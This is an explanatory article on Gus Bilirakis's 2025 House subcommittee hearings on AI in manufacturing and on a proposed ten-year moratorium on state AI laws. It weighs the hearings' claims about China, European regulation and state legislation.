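# Gus Bilirakis's House subcommittee hearings on AI regulation and US competitiveness

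## The subcommittee, its chairman and the road to May 2025

Gus Bilirakis, a Republican from Florida, chairs the US House subcommittee that handles consumer protection and much of the law on technology companies. In 2025 he led two hearings there on artificial intelligence (AI). The first, on 12 February, covered AI in factories and supply chains. The second, on 21 May, covered the regulation of AI and its effect on American leadership in the technology; the official transcript is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2025). A week before the May hearing, the full committee had approved a ten-year bar on state enforcement of most AI-specific laws (the moratorium). Members therefore argued about how strictly to regulate AI and whether states should regulate it at all.

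Bilirakis has led the subcommittee since 2023. In House Energy and Commerce Republicans' *Subcommittee Chair Bilirakis Opening Remarks on Competing with China*, he thanked Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the committee's chair, for selecting him. In 2023 the subcommittee was called Innovation, Data, and Commerce (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2023). It became Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade in 2025 under a new committee chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and Bilirakis chose manufacturing as the topic of his first hearing under that name.

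### What the subcommittee can do

The panel oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and writes bills on data privacy and product safety. *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, by its senior Democrat, Jan Schakowsky (2025), described much of its work as consumer protection. The subcommittee deals with AI as part of that work, for example when a chatbot misleads its users. Other committees handle copyright and military uses of AI.

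The chairman sets the subject and date of a hearing and invites most of the witnesses. House rules entitle the minority party to call witnesses too, and it usually gets one seat on a panel of four. For example, the House transcript of another committee's hearing in the same Congress lists three industry executives and one economist marked "Minority Witness". It is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general think when three witnesses agree with the chairman.

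A hearing has no legal force. Each member gets about five minutes to question the witnesses, and the committee publishes the testimony. Members amend and vote on bills at a separate meeting, the markup, and a bill approved there still has to pass both chambers and go to the president. A hearing gives the chairman a public record for or against a bill, and sometimes an early look at where his own members stand.

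Much of the argument in 2025 concerned preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The Constitution gives valid federal law priority over conflicting state law, but Congress decides how much room to leave the states. It can set a minimum standard and let states go further, write a single national rule and bar states from adding to it, or forbid state rules without supplying a federal one. The moratorium came close to the last option.

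Supporters of preemption usually point to a "patchwork" of AI laws that differ from state to state and so burden firms operating nationally. Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, called this patchwork "crippling" before a House panel in September 2025 and asked for a ten-year pause on state and local AI laws. At the same hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025), Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution replied that people would be open to exploitation without requirements for human oversight, disclosure and independent audits. "Patchwork" is a critic's term for what supporters of the state laws would call protections that Congress has failed to provide.

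### Privacy first, 2023 and 2024

Bilirakis came to AI through his work on privacy. His first hearing as chairman, *Economic Danger Zone* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2023), was held on 1 February 2023 and was about competition with China. R Street's *House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce Hearing Overview* reports that even there McMorris Rodgers called for a privacy law with one national standard. R Street is a free-market think tank, and its analyst testified that day.

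The subcommittee turned to AI itself on 18 October 2023. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (2023) lists five witnesses:

- Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software industry association
- Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies
- Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the FTC
- Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the Emerson Collective
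- Clark Gregg, an actor who spoke for the performers' union SAG-AFTRA

Bilirakis argued that Congress should pass a privacy law and that it would also help the country lead in AI, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. He reasoned that developers need large amounts of information to train their models, and that without a federal standard for collecting, storing and transferring it, bad actors could exploit the most sensitive parts. He had in mind the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had cleared the full committee by 53 votes to 2 in the previous Congress and would have overridden most state privacy laws in exchange for new federal rights.

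Leibowitz argued for that exchange. He preferred federal AI legislation to "a patchwork of state statutes", however well-meant, but he wanted a "muscular" federal law and judged the privacy bill stronger than any state's. Schakowsky counted 13 states with their own privacy laws and saw these laws as a reason for Congress to hurry. The law firm Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023) found that every witness and members of both parties favored building on the bill.

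So in 2023 a single national rule had bipartisan support, provided it came with substantive protections. It did not become law. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, doubted at the time that anything could pass, since the House had gone 16 days without a Speaker.

In 2024 the House's broadest work on AI took place outside the subcommittee. House leaders set up a bipartisan task force under Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force's report contains 66 findings and 85 recommendations, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Bilirakis's subcommittee kept to privacy and children's online safety that year. Obernolte sat on the subcommittee in 2025 and asked witnesses about the task force's work.

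### The manufacturing hearing of 12 February 2025

The hearing lasted just under three hours, and Bilirakis called it "educational". Its transcript is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in Manufacturing* (2025). By the time of the hearing, President Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI and called for an action plan within 180 days, according to Washington Technology's *GOP lawmakers seek industry input on crafting US-first AI regulatory regime*.

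Three of his four witnesses came from industry. Jason Oxman heads the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. Jeff Kinder ran product development and manufacturing software at Autodesk, and Barbara Humpton was chief executive of Siemens USA, the American subsidiary of the German engineering group. Elisabeth Reynolds, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on manufacturing policy in Biden's White House. The transcript gives none of the witnesses a party label, but eight of the ten Democrats who spoke questioned Reynolds. The only Republican who did was Kat Cammack of Florida, who asked all four witnesses whether the hearing had missed anything.

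Bilirakis opened by saying that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, dominated the headlines but was only one use of the technology. He wanted to draw attention to self-driving vehicles, which he welcomed as a person with a disability, and to software that predicts weak points in supply chains. Humpton explained that consumer systems learn from huge quantities of data from many sources, whereas an industrial system learns from a factory's own sensors in a controlled setting. One such system compares every car door on a production line with a model of a perfect door and flags the defects. Another monitors 10,000 machines for a carmaker and warns of failures up to six months ahead.

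Humpton (2025), in *Written Testimony of Siemens USA CEO Barbara Humpton*, asked Congress to treat industrial AI separately from consumer products, and Obernolte suggested that the rules for the two should probably be "pretty different". This argument supports lighter rules for factories but does little for the makers of chatbots. Humpton herself told Obernolte that with consumer AI "we are running dramatic risks across our entire society". The two kinds of AI are also harder to separate than they suggested. Siemens sells a generative assistant for factory workers, and Humpton described typing a plain-English request and watching the computer write the code for a sorting machine.

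In his opening statement, Bilirakis said that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot had drawn worldwide attention in January, was collecting Americans' personal data and sharing it with the Chinese Communist Party. He gave no evidence for the sharing, and no witness took up the claim. His complaint was about data, in line with his position in 2023. He did not use DeepSeek to argue that China was catching up in AI or that American rules were too strict.

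The witnesses mostly wanted money, trained workers and easier exports. Oxman asked for tax credits for advanced manufacturing and the return of a rule that let companies deduct research spending in the year they incurred it. He also wanted access to federal datasets and a rewrite of the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that limited exports of advanced AI chips and models. Kinder asked for tax credits and cheap capital for small and medium-sized manufacturers, and training in digital skills.

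In *AI in Manufacturing*, Reynolds (2025) proposed federal matching funds for state programs that help small manufacturers adopt new technology. The country has about 250,000 such firms, and she saw no existing way to reach even a fifth of them. She also proposed new ways to finance first factories, and she alone formally recommended limits on tariffs.

The evidence for AI's benefits came largely from companies and their associations. Bilirakis cited a National Association of Manufacturers finding that 72 percent of manufacturers using AI reported lower costs and better efficiency. Oxman described an Ericsson plant in Texas where output per employee had risen by 120 percent. These self-reported results and hand-picked cases make it plausible that AI is worth the investment in a well-equipped factory, but they are weak evidence of its value to the small firms that, according to Kinder and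 Reynolds, struggle to invest in it.

### Jobs, federal money and China

Democrats spent much of their time on the new administration. Pallone attacked the access Elon Musk's team had gained to government records, the freeze on federal funds and the threat of a trade war. He defended the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor production, and the $369 billion for energy in the Inflation Reduction Act. Kathy Castor of Florida described a minerals developer who could not get answers from the Department of Energy about halted payments. Bilirakis replied good-humoredly to Pallone that the honeymoon was over and the president was doing what he had promised.

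Reynolds, who supplied the Democrats' figures, credited recent laws with $450 billion of private investment in more than 40 semiconductor facilities and said each federal dollar had brought in four to seven private dollars. That ratio does not show how much companies would have invested anyway. Her point about disruption is easier to accept, since firms had made plans around federal commitments and more than 400 announced clean-energy projects had yet to break ground. On tariffs, even Humpton conceded to Kim Schrier of Washington that no business would ask for more cost in its supply chain, though she also praised the administration's support for manufacturing.

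Schakowsky asked whether AI would make ordinary workers' jobs disappear. Humpton had already answered no in her opening statement and pointed to 500,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs. The manufacturers' association put the figure at 412,000, while Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, citing Kinder's testimony, put it at 622,000. A shortage of workers today does not show how AI will affect employment later. Reynolds was more guarded than Humpton. She told Schakowsky that technology had already widened inequality and hollowed out middle-class jobs, but that AI could help less-educated workers if employers used it to extend their skills. In her written testimony, she said she expected new manufacturing jobs to come more slowly, partly because of AI and automation.

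Both parties cited China to support policies they already wanted. Russ Fulcher of Idaho, the subcommittee's vice chairman, said China outproduced the United States in 9 of the top 11 manufacturing industries, and John James of Michigan accused it of stealing intellectual property and using slave labor. Both saw faster adoption of AI as the answer. Castor said China was "cheering" the funding freeze. Competition with China could justify either deregulation or subsidy, and hardly anyone at the hearing tried to show which would do more to help the United States compete.

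State AI laws came up only briefly. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, asked Humpton whether differing rules across states and countries made it harder for manufacturers to adopt AI. She replied that her staff were "burning a lot of calories" keeping track of the rules, but she named no law and gave no cost. In her written testimony, she said that state bills' broad definitions of an AI "actor" could hurt small and medium-sized manufacturers. Oxman twice cited Europe as a place where regulation had set AI back.

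The manufacturers' association came closest to asking Congress to preempt state AI laws. In a statement that Republicans submitted, printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), it urged lawmakers to review existing law before writing new AI rules. It also asked for a federal privacy law that would fully preempt state privacy laws, to avoid a patchwork. No witness who testified asked Congress to override state AI laws, and Bilirakis did not raise the idea.

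The full committee held a hearing on AI and energy on 9 April (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). By mid-May, its Republicans had approved the moratorium. In remarks prepared for Bilirakis's next AI hearing, Schrier called the moratorium "a giant gift to Big Tech" (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Rep. Schrier Opening at Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

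## The two cases put to the subcommittee on 21 May 2025

According to Obernolte, Bilirakis had already scheduled the May hearing when the full committee voted on the moratorium. But the hearing became a debate about that vote. Members disagreed about what the moratorium would do and whether it was a good idea, so its wording matters to both cases.

### What the moratorium barred

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Title IV—Energy and Commerce, Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) contains the version of the ban that the committee considered on 13 and 14 May. This version would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the bill became law. It covered existing laws as well as new ones, which states could still have passed.

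The definitions were broad. "Automated decision system" meant any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The ban therefore covered much more than chatbots, including software that screens tenants, ranks job applicants or reviews insurance claims.

A list of exceptions described the state laws that would survive. These were laws that:

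- mainly remove legal obstacles to AI or help people put it to use
- mainly speed up licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures in ways that help AI spread
- place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling or liability, for example), unless federal law imposes it or a general law treats comparable non-AI systems the same way
- charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, reflects costs and applies equally to comparable systems

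Supporters cited the wording about general laws to argue that ordinary consumer protection would continue. Obernolte told critics to read the bill. He said states could still enforce laws that did not specifically target AI, such as those against fraud and deceptive business practices.

His intention was clear, but the drafting was less so. The word "and" links the conditions, so on a literal reading a state law had to meet all of them. A general fraud statute would fail because its main purpose is not to help AI spread. A court might have avoided that result by finding that such a statute does not regulate AI. The law firm DLA Piper treated the effect on general statutes as an open question.

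The moratorium was part of the reconciliation bill, the large tax and spending package that Republicans could pass in the Senate by a simple majority. It sat in a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that this placement was deliberate. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills, so a link to spending gave the moratorium a better chance of surviving a challenge. Inside Global Tech reported that the committee rejected Pallone's amendment to remove the moratorium and approved the measure 29 to 24, with Democrats united against it.

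The House passed the bill on 22 May, the day after the hearing. That version, published by the U.S. Congress, limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The criminal exception met one of the Democrats' objections but did not protect state rules that rely on civil penalties, such as many disclosure requirements. The moratorium never became law.

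### The witnesses and the chairman

Three of the four witnesses favored a single national approach. Sean Heather handles international regulation for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the think tank R Street. Marc Bhargava is a managing director at General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has backed more than 800 start-ups, including the AI developer Anthropic.

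The fourth witness was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who had also testified in 2023. Of the eight Democrats who asked questions, seven questioned Kak and the eighth, Trahan, questioned Bhargava. The only Republican to question Kak was Cliff Bentz of Oregon, who asked the whole panel how to fund AI.

Bilirakis opened by saying that AI could transform the economy and that longstanding consumer protection laws already applied to it, so Congress should take care before placing "additional obligations" on the firms that build or deploy AI systems. Many AI companies were small start-ups, he said, and heavy-handed rules might mean that "the next great American company never makes it". He added that China was close behind and that Europe wanted to write the world's rules for AI. He expected the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates systems according to their risk, to chill innovation as the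 EU's data protection law (the GDPR) had. He also worried that European regulators would use such laws to single out American companies.

All of this concerned what Congress and Europe might do. Bilirakis did not mention state AI laws in his opening statement as delivered or in the prepared text, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*. He does not argue for the moratorium anywhere in the printed transcript.

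His remarks between other members' questions suggest that he wanted a federal law. When Schakowsky said that Congress should discuss "smart regulation", he replied that he could not agree more, and he later praised Obernolte's work on a national framework. None of this shows that he opposed the moratorium, but at this hearing it was other Republicans and two of the witnesses who argued for it.

### The case for one national rule and a pause on state laws

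John Joyce of Pennsylvania, the full committee's vice chairman, read Guthrie's statement arguing against a patchwork of AI laws. Legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions, requirements and methods of enforcement. Guthrie argued that large companies could afford to comply with 50 sets of rules but start-ups could not. He said he did not want a "wild-west" market, and he praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed two days earlier, as the right kind of law because it filled a specific gap in existing law. The act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

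Obernolte gave the fullest defense of the moratorium. He rejected the charge that it was a gift to large technology companies, arguing that they could cope with a thousand state laws while "two innovators in a garage" could not. He said it was in a spending bill because Republicans wanted the federal government to benefit from AI as private industry had, and he thought it made no sense to spend $500 million on AI while state laws interfered with its deployment. Guthrie added in his statement that state rules might stop companies from building the tools federal agencies needed, or make taxpayers pay more for them.

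The start-up argument is serious, because the fixed costs of compliance weigh more on small firms, but it does not require a ban this wide. The moratorium protected the largest developers as fully as the smallest, and Congress could have exempted small firms from state rules instead. The spending argument is weaker, because the money was for the Commerce Department's own work on federal systems, while the ban covered state rules on landlords, insurers and employers that had little to do with federal purchasing.

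Thierer made the broadest version of the case, arguing that American AI companies risked being squeezed between a "Brussels effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento effect" of state mandates, the latter named after California's capital. He said the internet had flourished because Congress let it be "born free" in the 1990s, and that AI deserved the same treatment. An entrepreneur facing hundreds of different definitions and liability threats, he warned, might never build the next great application. He told Gabe Evans of Colorado that state bills differed even in how they defined "artificial intelligence".

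Thierer disputed that consumers would go unprotected in the meantime. He said laws on unfair practices and civil rights already covered AI, and quoted statements to that effect by Biden-era regulators and the Massachusetts attorney general. States could also write new technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever technology a company uses. When Evans asked whether states could still keep children safe, Thierer answered "absolutely." He added that the bill stated its primary purpose as removing legal obstacles to AI, but in the bill that phrase describes the state laws that would survive the moratorium.

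Thierer's best evidence came from Democratic governors, who had no obvious reason to help House Republicans. Jared Polis had signed Colorado's AI law in 2024 while warning of the "complex compliance regime" it would create, and had since endorsed a federal moratorium. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about a "patchwork quilt of regulations". Gavin Newsom had vetoed a major AI bill in California, but his veto also counts somewhat against Thierer's argument, because it shows that a state can reject a bad bill without a federal moratorium.

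He cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on the internet. The act shows that Congress can pause state action to protect a young industry, but it dealt with taxes. An equivalent for AI would have been far narrower than a ban on enforcing almost any rule written for the technology.

Heather devoted most of his testimony to Europe. He said the European Union had regulated before anyone had documented a need, and had failed to check whether existing laws on products and services already dealt with the problem. He also said the AI Act would make companies disclose sensitive business information to regulators and possibly to competitors. He argued that Americans should care because other countries were considering similar laws and because bills in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia resembled Europe's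 approach.

When Obernolte asked about the moratorium, Heather said the Chamber would support it. He argued that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, and that the United States should take a "timeout" to get federal policy right. The comparison supports adopting a common federal policy, but not suspending state laws before one exists. The European Union replaced separate national laws with a common one, whereas the moratorium would have suspended state laws with no federal law to replace them.

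Heather also tried to show that existing rules were enough. Marc Veasey of Texas had described a Washington Post investigation into New Orleans police, who had secretly used facial recognition cameras in ways inconsistent with a city ordinance. Heather replied that this sounded like a failure of enforcement and had nothing to do with AI policy. But an ordinance on facial recognition is a local rule about AI, and the moratorium might well have stopped New Orleans from enforcing it.

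### Bhargava's case for federal rules soon

Bhargava did not mention the moratorium in his spoken testimony, though Obernolte counted him as a supporter "with some caveats". Bhargava wanted one national framework, and he partly blamed the growth of state laws on Congress, which he said had "not stepped up" with one.

Bhargava knew the problem from founding a digital-asset company, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later bought. He had struggled to compete with a larger rival because he lacked the lawyers to check the rules state by state. But he also warned that having no guardrails at all could harm society and erode public trust. Laurel Lee of Florida asked him whether model cards should be voluntary. These are short standard documents in which a developer describes a system's purpose, limits and training data. Bhargava thought the government could require them across the industry,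 as long as the demands were minimal and officials had the skill to assess what companies sent in.

Bhargava also cited a different precedent from Thierer's, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he credited with replacing a patchwork of state internet laws with a national framework. Under that model, Congress writes rules that replace the states'. He told members that AI models changed every three to six months and urged Congress to move faster than it had in the past. A ten-year moratorium is hard to reconcile with that advice. Schrier used the same point about speed to argue against the moratorium, saying that three months was a long time in AI and ten years "an infinity".

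### The case for keeping state laws until Congress acts

Kak began by arguing that the moratorium would benefit the firms leading the AI market, which were largely the ones Congress had failed to regulate for more than a decade. Smaller developers depended on those firms for computing power and access to customers, she said, and freeing the whole industry from state rules would do little to change that. She called the moratorium an affront to common sense at a time when few federal AI laws existed.

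She then described the state laws at risk. About half of the AI bills proposed in the states dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and states had acted on these well before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Other states had acted against AI-assisted scams or required companies to tell people when AI affected their healthcare, education or employment. Kak considered these measures a minimum and denied that they had anything in common with European law. She described Colorado's act as a set of basic disclosures and impact assessments, which made it sound much milder than it had in Thierer's and Evans's criticism.

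Kak replied that existing general laws usually help people only after they have been harmed, through slow and expensive lawsuits, and that some harm cannot be remedied. She also pointed out that many of AI's customers are small businesses, which without state protections would also be exposed to vendors making claims they cannot back up. The Republicans treated small firms mainly as developers burdened by rules, and none of them responded to this point.

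The Democrats mostly objected that no replacement for the state laws was ready. Schrier read a statement in which Pallone said Republicans would suspend those laws with "absolutely no national bill ready to go". Pallone also asked who would enforce a federal law if one passed, since the Trump administration was firing technical experts and weakening independent commissions. Yvette Clarke of New York cited the attempt to remove the FTC's Democratic commissioners. The objection about enforcement bears directly on Bilirakis's opening argument, because the FTC enforces many of the longstanding laws he had in mind.

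Clarke called state laws the only recourse consumers had until Congress acted, and thought the subcommittee should have held its hearing before the vote. Schakowsky, whose main concern was scams, said the right length for a moratorium was "zero time". Darren Soto of Florida accepted that the committee's job was to write a single national law, but he saw the states as essential in the meantime because bills on privacy, social media and self-driving cars had stalled for years.

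Schrier and Trahan overstated the bill's effect. Schrier said that no state would be able to regulate anything, and Trahan spoke of "blanket immunity" for technology companies, but federal law would still have applied, and so would general state law if Obernolte's reading was right. The critics were right, though, that states would have lost the power to enforce duties written specifically for AI, such as telling a patient that software had helped decide her treatment, and that the bill offered nothing to replace those duties.

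State officials made the same case in writing. Castor said 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress to defend laws on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes aimed at voters, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. The House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript lists that letter, dated 16 May, along with others from the National Conference of State Legislatures and members of Virginia's General Assembly. State officials have an interest in keeping their powers, but they also enforce these laws and hear the complaints. Business groups, including the Nebraska Chamber of Commerce and the Business Council of New York State, also wrote in.

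### Which should come first

The two sides' goals were closer than the tone of the hearing suggested. Trahan, one of the moratorium's fiercest critics, conceded that a patchwork of state laws "is not good for innovation, for business, or consumers". Kevin Mullin of California wanted Congress to do most of the legislating, as long as it avoided blanket preemption. In his statement, Guthrie called for a federal approach that would protect consumers when people misused AI, and Obernolte said that lasting rules had to be bipartisan.

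The two sides disagreed about whether Congress should pass national protections before preempting state AI laws. Castor accused Republicans of putting the cart before the horse, and Schrier wanted the protections first. Obernolte thought that order would fail. He said states that had passed their own privacy laws felt a "creative ownership" over them and had become the main opponents of a national standard. He argued that a moratorium would prevent the same thing with AI. He said nobody wanted the pause to last ten years and that he would prefer months, but that a long period would push everyone to negotiate.

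Trahan, by contrast, argued from the same history that a moratorium would give Congress another reason to delay. She said Republican leaders had killed the last privacy bill once the large technology companies began lobbying against it. Bilirakis reminded Soto that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier privacy bill when they ran the House. If leaders of both parties have stopped such bills, there is further reason to doubt that Congress would have filled the gap quickly.

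Trahan had the stronger argument. While state laws are in force, companies that want a single rule have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for one. The moratorium would have given them ten years of relief from state AI laws without requiring anything in return, and the pressure to negotiate would have fallen on those who wanted protections. The privacy bill that Bilirakis supported in 2023 offered preemption in exchange for new federal rights, but the moratorium would have granted preemption before any such rights were agreed.

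In his statement, Pallone also cited the report of Obernolte's own task force to argue against him. The report had recommended that Congress study preemption, and that any preemption of state AI laws be precise in its definitions and scope. The moratorium, however, covered almost any software that scores or classifies people. Obernolte spoke at length about the task force but did not answer this criticism.

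A year later, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) tried to settle which measure should come first by proposing both at once in a joint draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

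## What the claims about China, Europe and state laws rest on

Most of the numbers that members and witnesses used on 21 May came from real sources, but many measured something other than the point in dispute. The biggest gap concerned the moratorium, because nobody at the hearing could say how much complying with state AI laws cost companies.

### How far China is behind

Russ Fulcher asked Bhargava whether the United States still led in AI. Bhargava said it did, but narrowly. He said many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there", and that the United States had four or five leading laboratories while China generally had two. He gives no source for either estimate in the House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript. The percentage is hard to interpret without a source, because the size of a gap in test scores depends on how difficult the test is.

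Heather's numbers are easier to trace. He said that private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was 12 times China's, and that the country produced 40 state-of-the-art models that year to China's 15 and Europe's 3. These figures match Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), which puts private investment at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. But Heather left out the finding, reported alongside the model counts, that the gap between American and Chinese models on major benchmarks had shrunk from double digits in 2023 to near parity in 2024.

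Private investment figures also leave out much of what China spends. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, and adding it to China's private investment for 2024 would cut the American lead from 12 times to about six. This calculation is rough because it assumes steady spending and leaves out American public money. Heather was still right that far more money goes into AI in the United States.

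The model counts have moved in China's favor. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 2 from Europe. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons that include technical advances and historical importance, so the list doesn't cover every model. Still, it shows that Bhargava's figure of two Chinese laboratories is now too low. Alibaba had 11 models on the 2025 list, which also included models from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

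Estimates of the gap in late 2026 differ widely depending on which test scores are used. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Later that month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the new version and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Kimi fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one. Its score was 72 percent of the leader's, well below Bhargava's range.

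Estimates in months agree more closely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months. The gap can be wider in some fields. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in July performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

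China was therefore about seven to nine months behind in 2026. Bilirakis's remark that it was "close on our heels" was fair in 2025 and still is. But the claim that state laws could end the US lead needs separate evidence, and the hearing produced none. Accounts of the gap usually give other causes. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was weak in advanced chips and fundamental AI architecture. 祁 discussed computing power and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. American companies also kept their lead while states continued to pass AI laws. The lead did not depend on blocking those laws, though they may have slowed some companies.

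### Fines and compliance costs in Europe

In his first question, Bilirakis said that American companies had paid 83 percent of all fines under the GDPR and asked Heather whether Europe was targeting American innovators. Heather said yes. The figure is plausible, but it is a share of the total amount fined, not of the number of cases, so a few very large fines dominate it. The GDPR lets regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, so the largest companies face the largest fines, and most of the largest internet companies are American. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 made up about a fifth of the total regulators had imposed by January 2025, by DLA Piper's count.

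Showing discrimination would require comparing American companies with others of similar size that broke the same rules. Heather offered no such comparison for the GDPR, though he said that American companies received larger competition fines than European cartels. One recent case was evidence against discrimination, as Ireland's regulator had fined the Chinese-owned app TikTok €530 million less than three weeks before the hearing. Heather also said that European courts had annulled or reduced some fines against American companies. Companies have therefore not necessarily paid the full fines, and they can challenge unfair treatment in court.

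Guthrie, citing a study he did not name, said that complying with just one requirement of the EU AI Act would cost €330,000. That figure matches the top of a range in a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the European Commission. The study estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check and document its products. The act requires such a system only from providers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and a company that already had one would pay much less. Most start-ups would not face this cost, but it would be a serious burden for a small one selling hiring software.

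Thierer and Russell Fry both quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article saying that European businesses spend 40 percent of their IT budgets complying with regulations. The figure appears to come from a survey commissioned by Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and has an interest in lighter rules. Companies estimated their own spending, and the question covered regulation in general. The AI Act can explain very little of the total, because by May 2025 only its bans on certain uses and a duty to train staff applied.

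Bhargava gave a more specific example, telling Guthrie that Article 10 of the act required datasets to be "free of errors" and that he had probably never seen one that was. The Commission's original proposal did say that, but the final law requires it only "to the best extent possible". His stronger example was that companies in his firm's portfolio had sent European auditors material on three models and waited more than a year without really hearing back.

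Trahan called the EU's technology laws "imperfect" but argued that regulation was a poor explanation for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. She said the United States had done more than Europe to fund basic science since the Second World War, welcome skilled immigrants and treat bankrupt founders leniently. Her argument closely follows an article printed in the hearing's list of documents, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford also points to Europe's shallow capital markets and its divided digital market. Thierer used a phrase Bradford coined, "Brussels effect", to argue nearly the opposite.

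The timing supports Trahan and Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so that law cannot explain why Europe had no equivalents. Bhargava mostly agreed with Trahan. He said immigrants or their children had founded 46 percent of Fortune 500 companies. He also said Europe's many languages and fragmented markets had held companies back, but he thought regulation had too. Heather said Mario Draghi had blamed burdensome regulation in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi did criticize regulation, but he also blamed expensive energy, fragmented markets and too little investment.

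Bilirakis could have made a better case about the GDPR with data on apps than he did with fines. The economist Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. That is good evidence that a broad privacy law can reduce the supply of new products. It also counts against the kind of federal privacy law that Bilirakis and most Democrats wanted.

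European officials have since accepted part of the criticism. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR and delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Meanwhile, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. If Trahan and Bhargava are right about immigration, that decline could matter more to American leadership in AI than a state disclosure law.

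### A thousand bills and one much-discussed law

Guthrie, Obernolte, Thierer and Heather all cited 1,000 state AI bills, which was an accurate count of those introduced since January. But companies do not have to comply with a bill until it becomes law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted in 38 states across the whole 2025 session, and some of those set up studies or governed the states' own use of AI. Obernolte was therefore far off when he described two innovators in a garage facing "a thousand different State laws."

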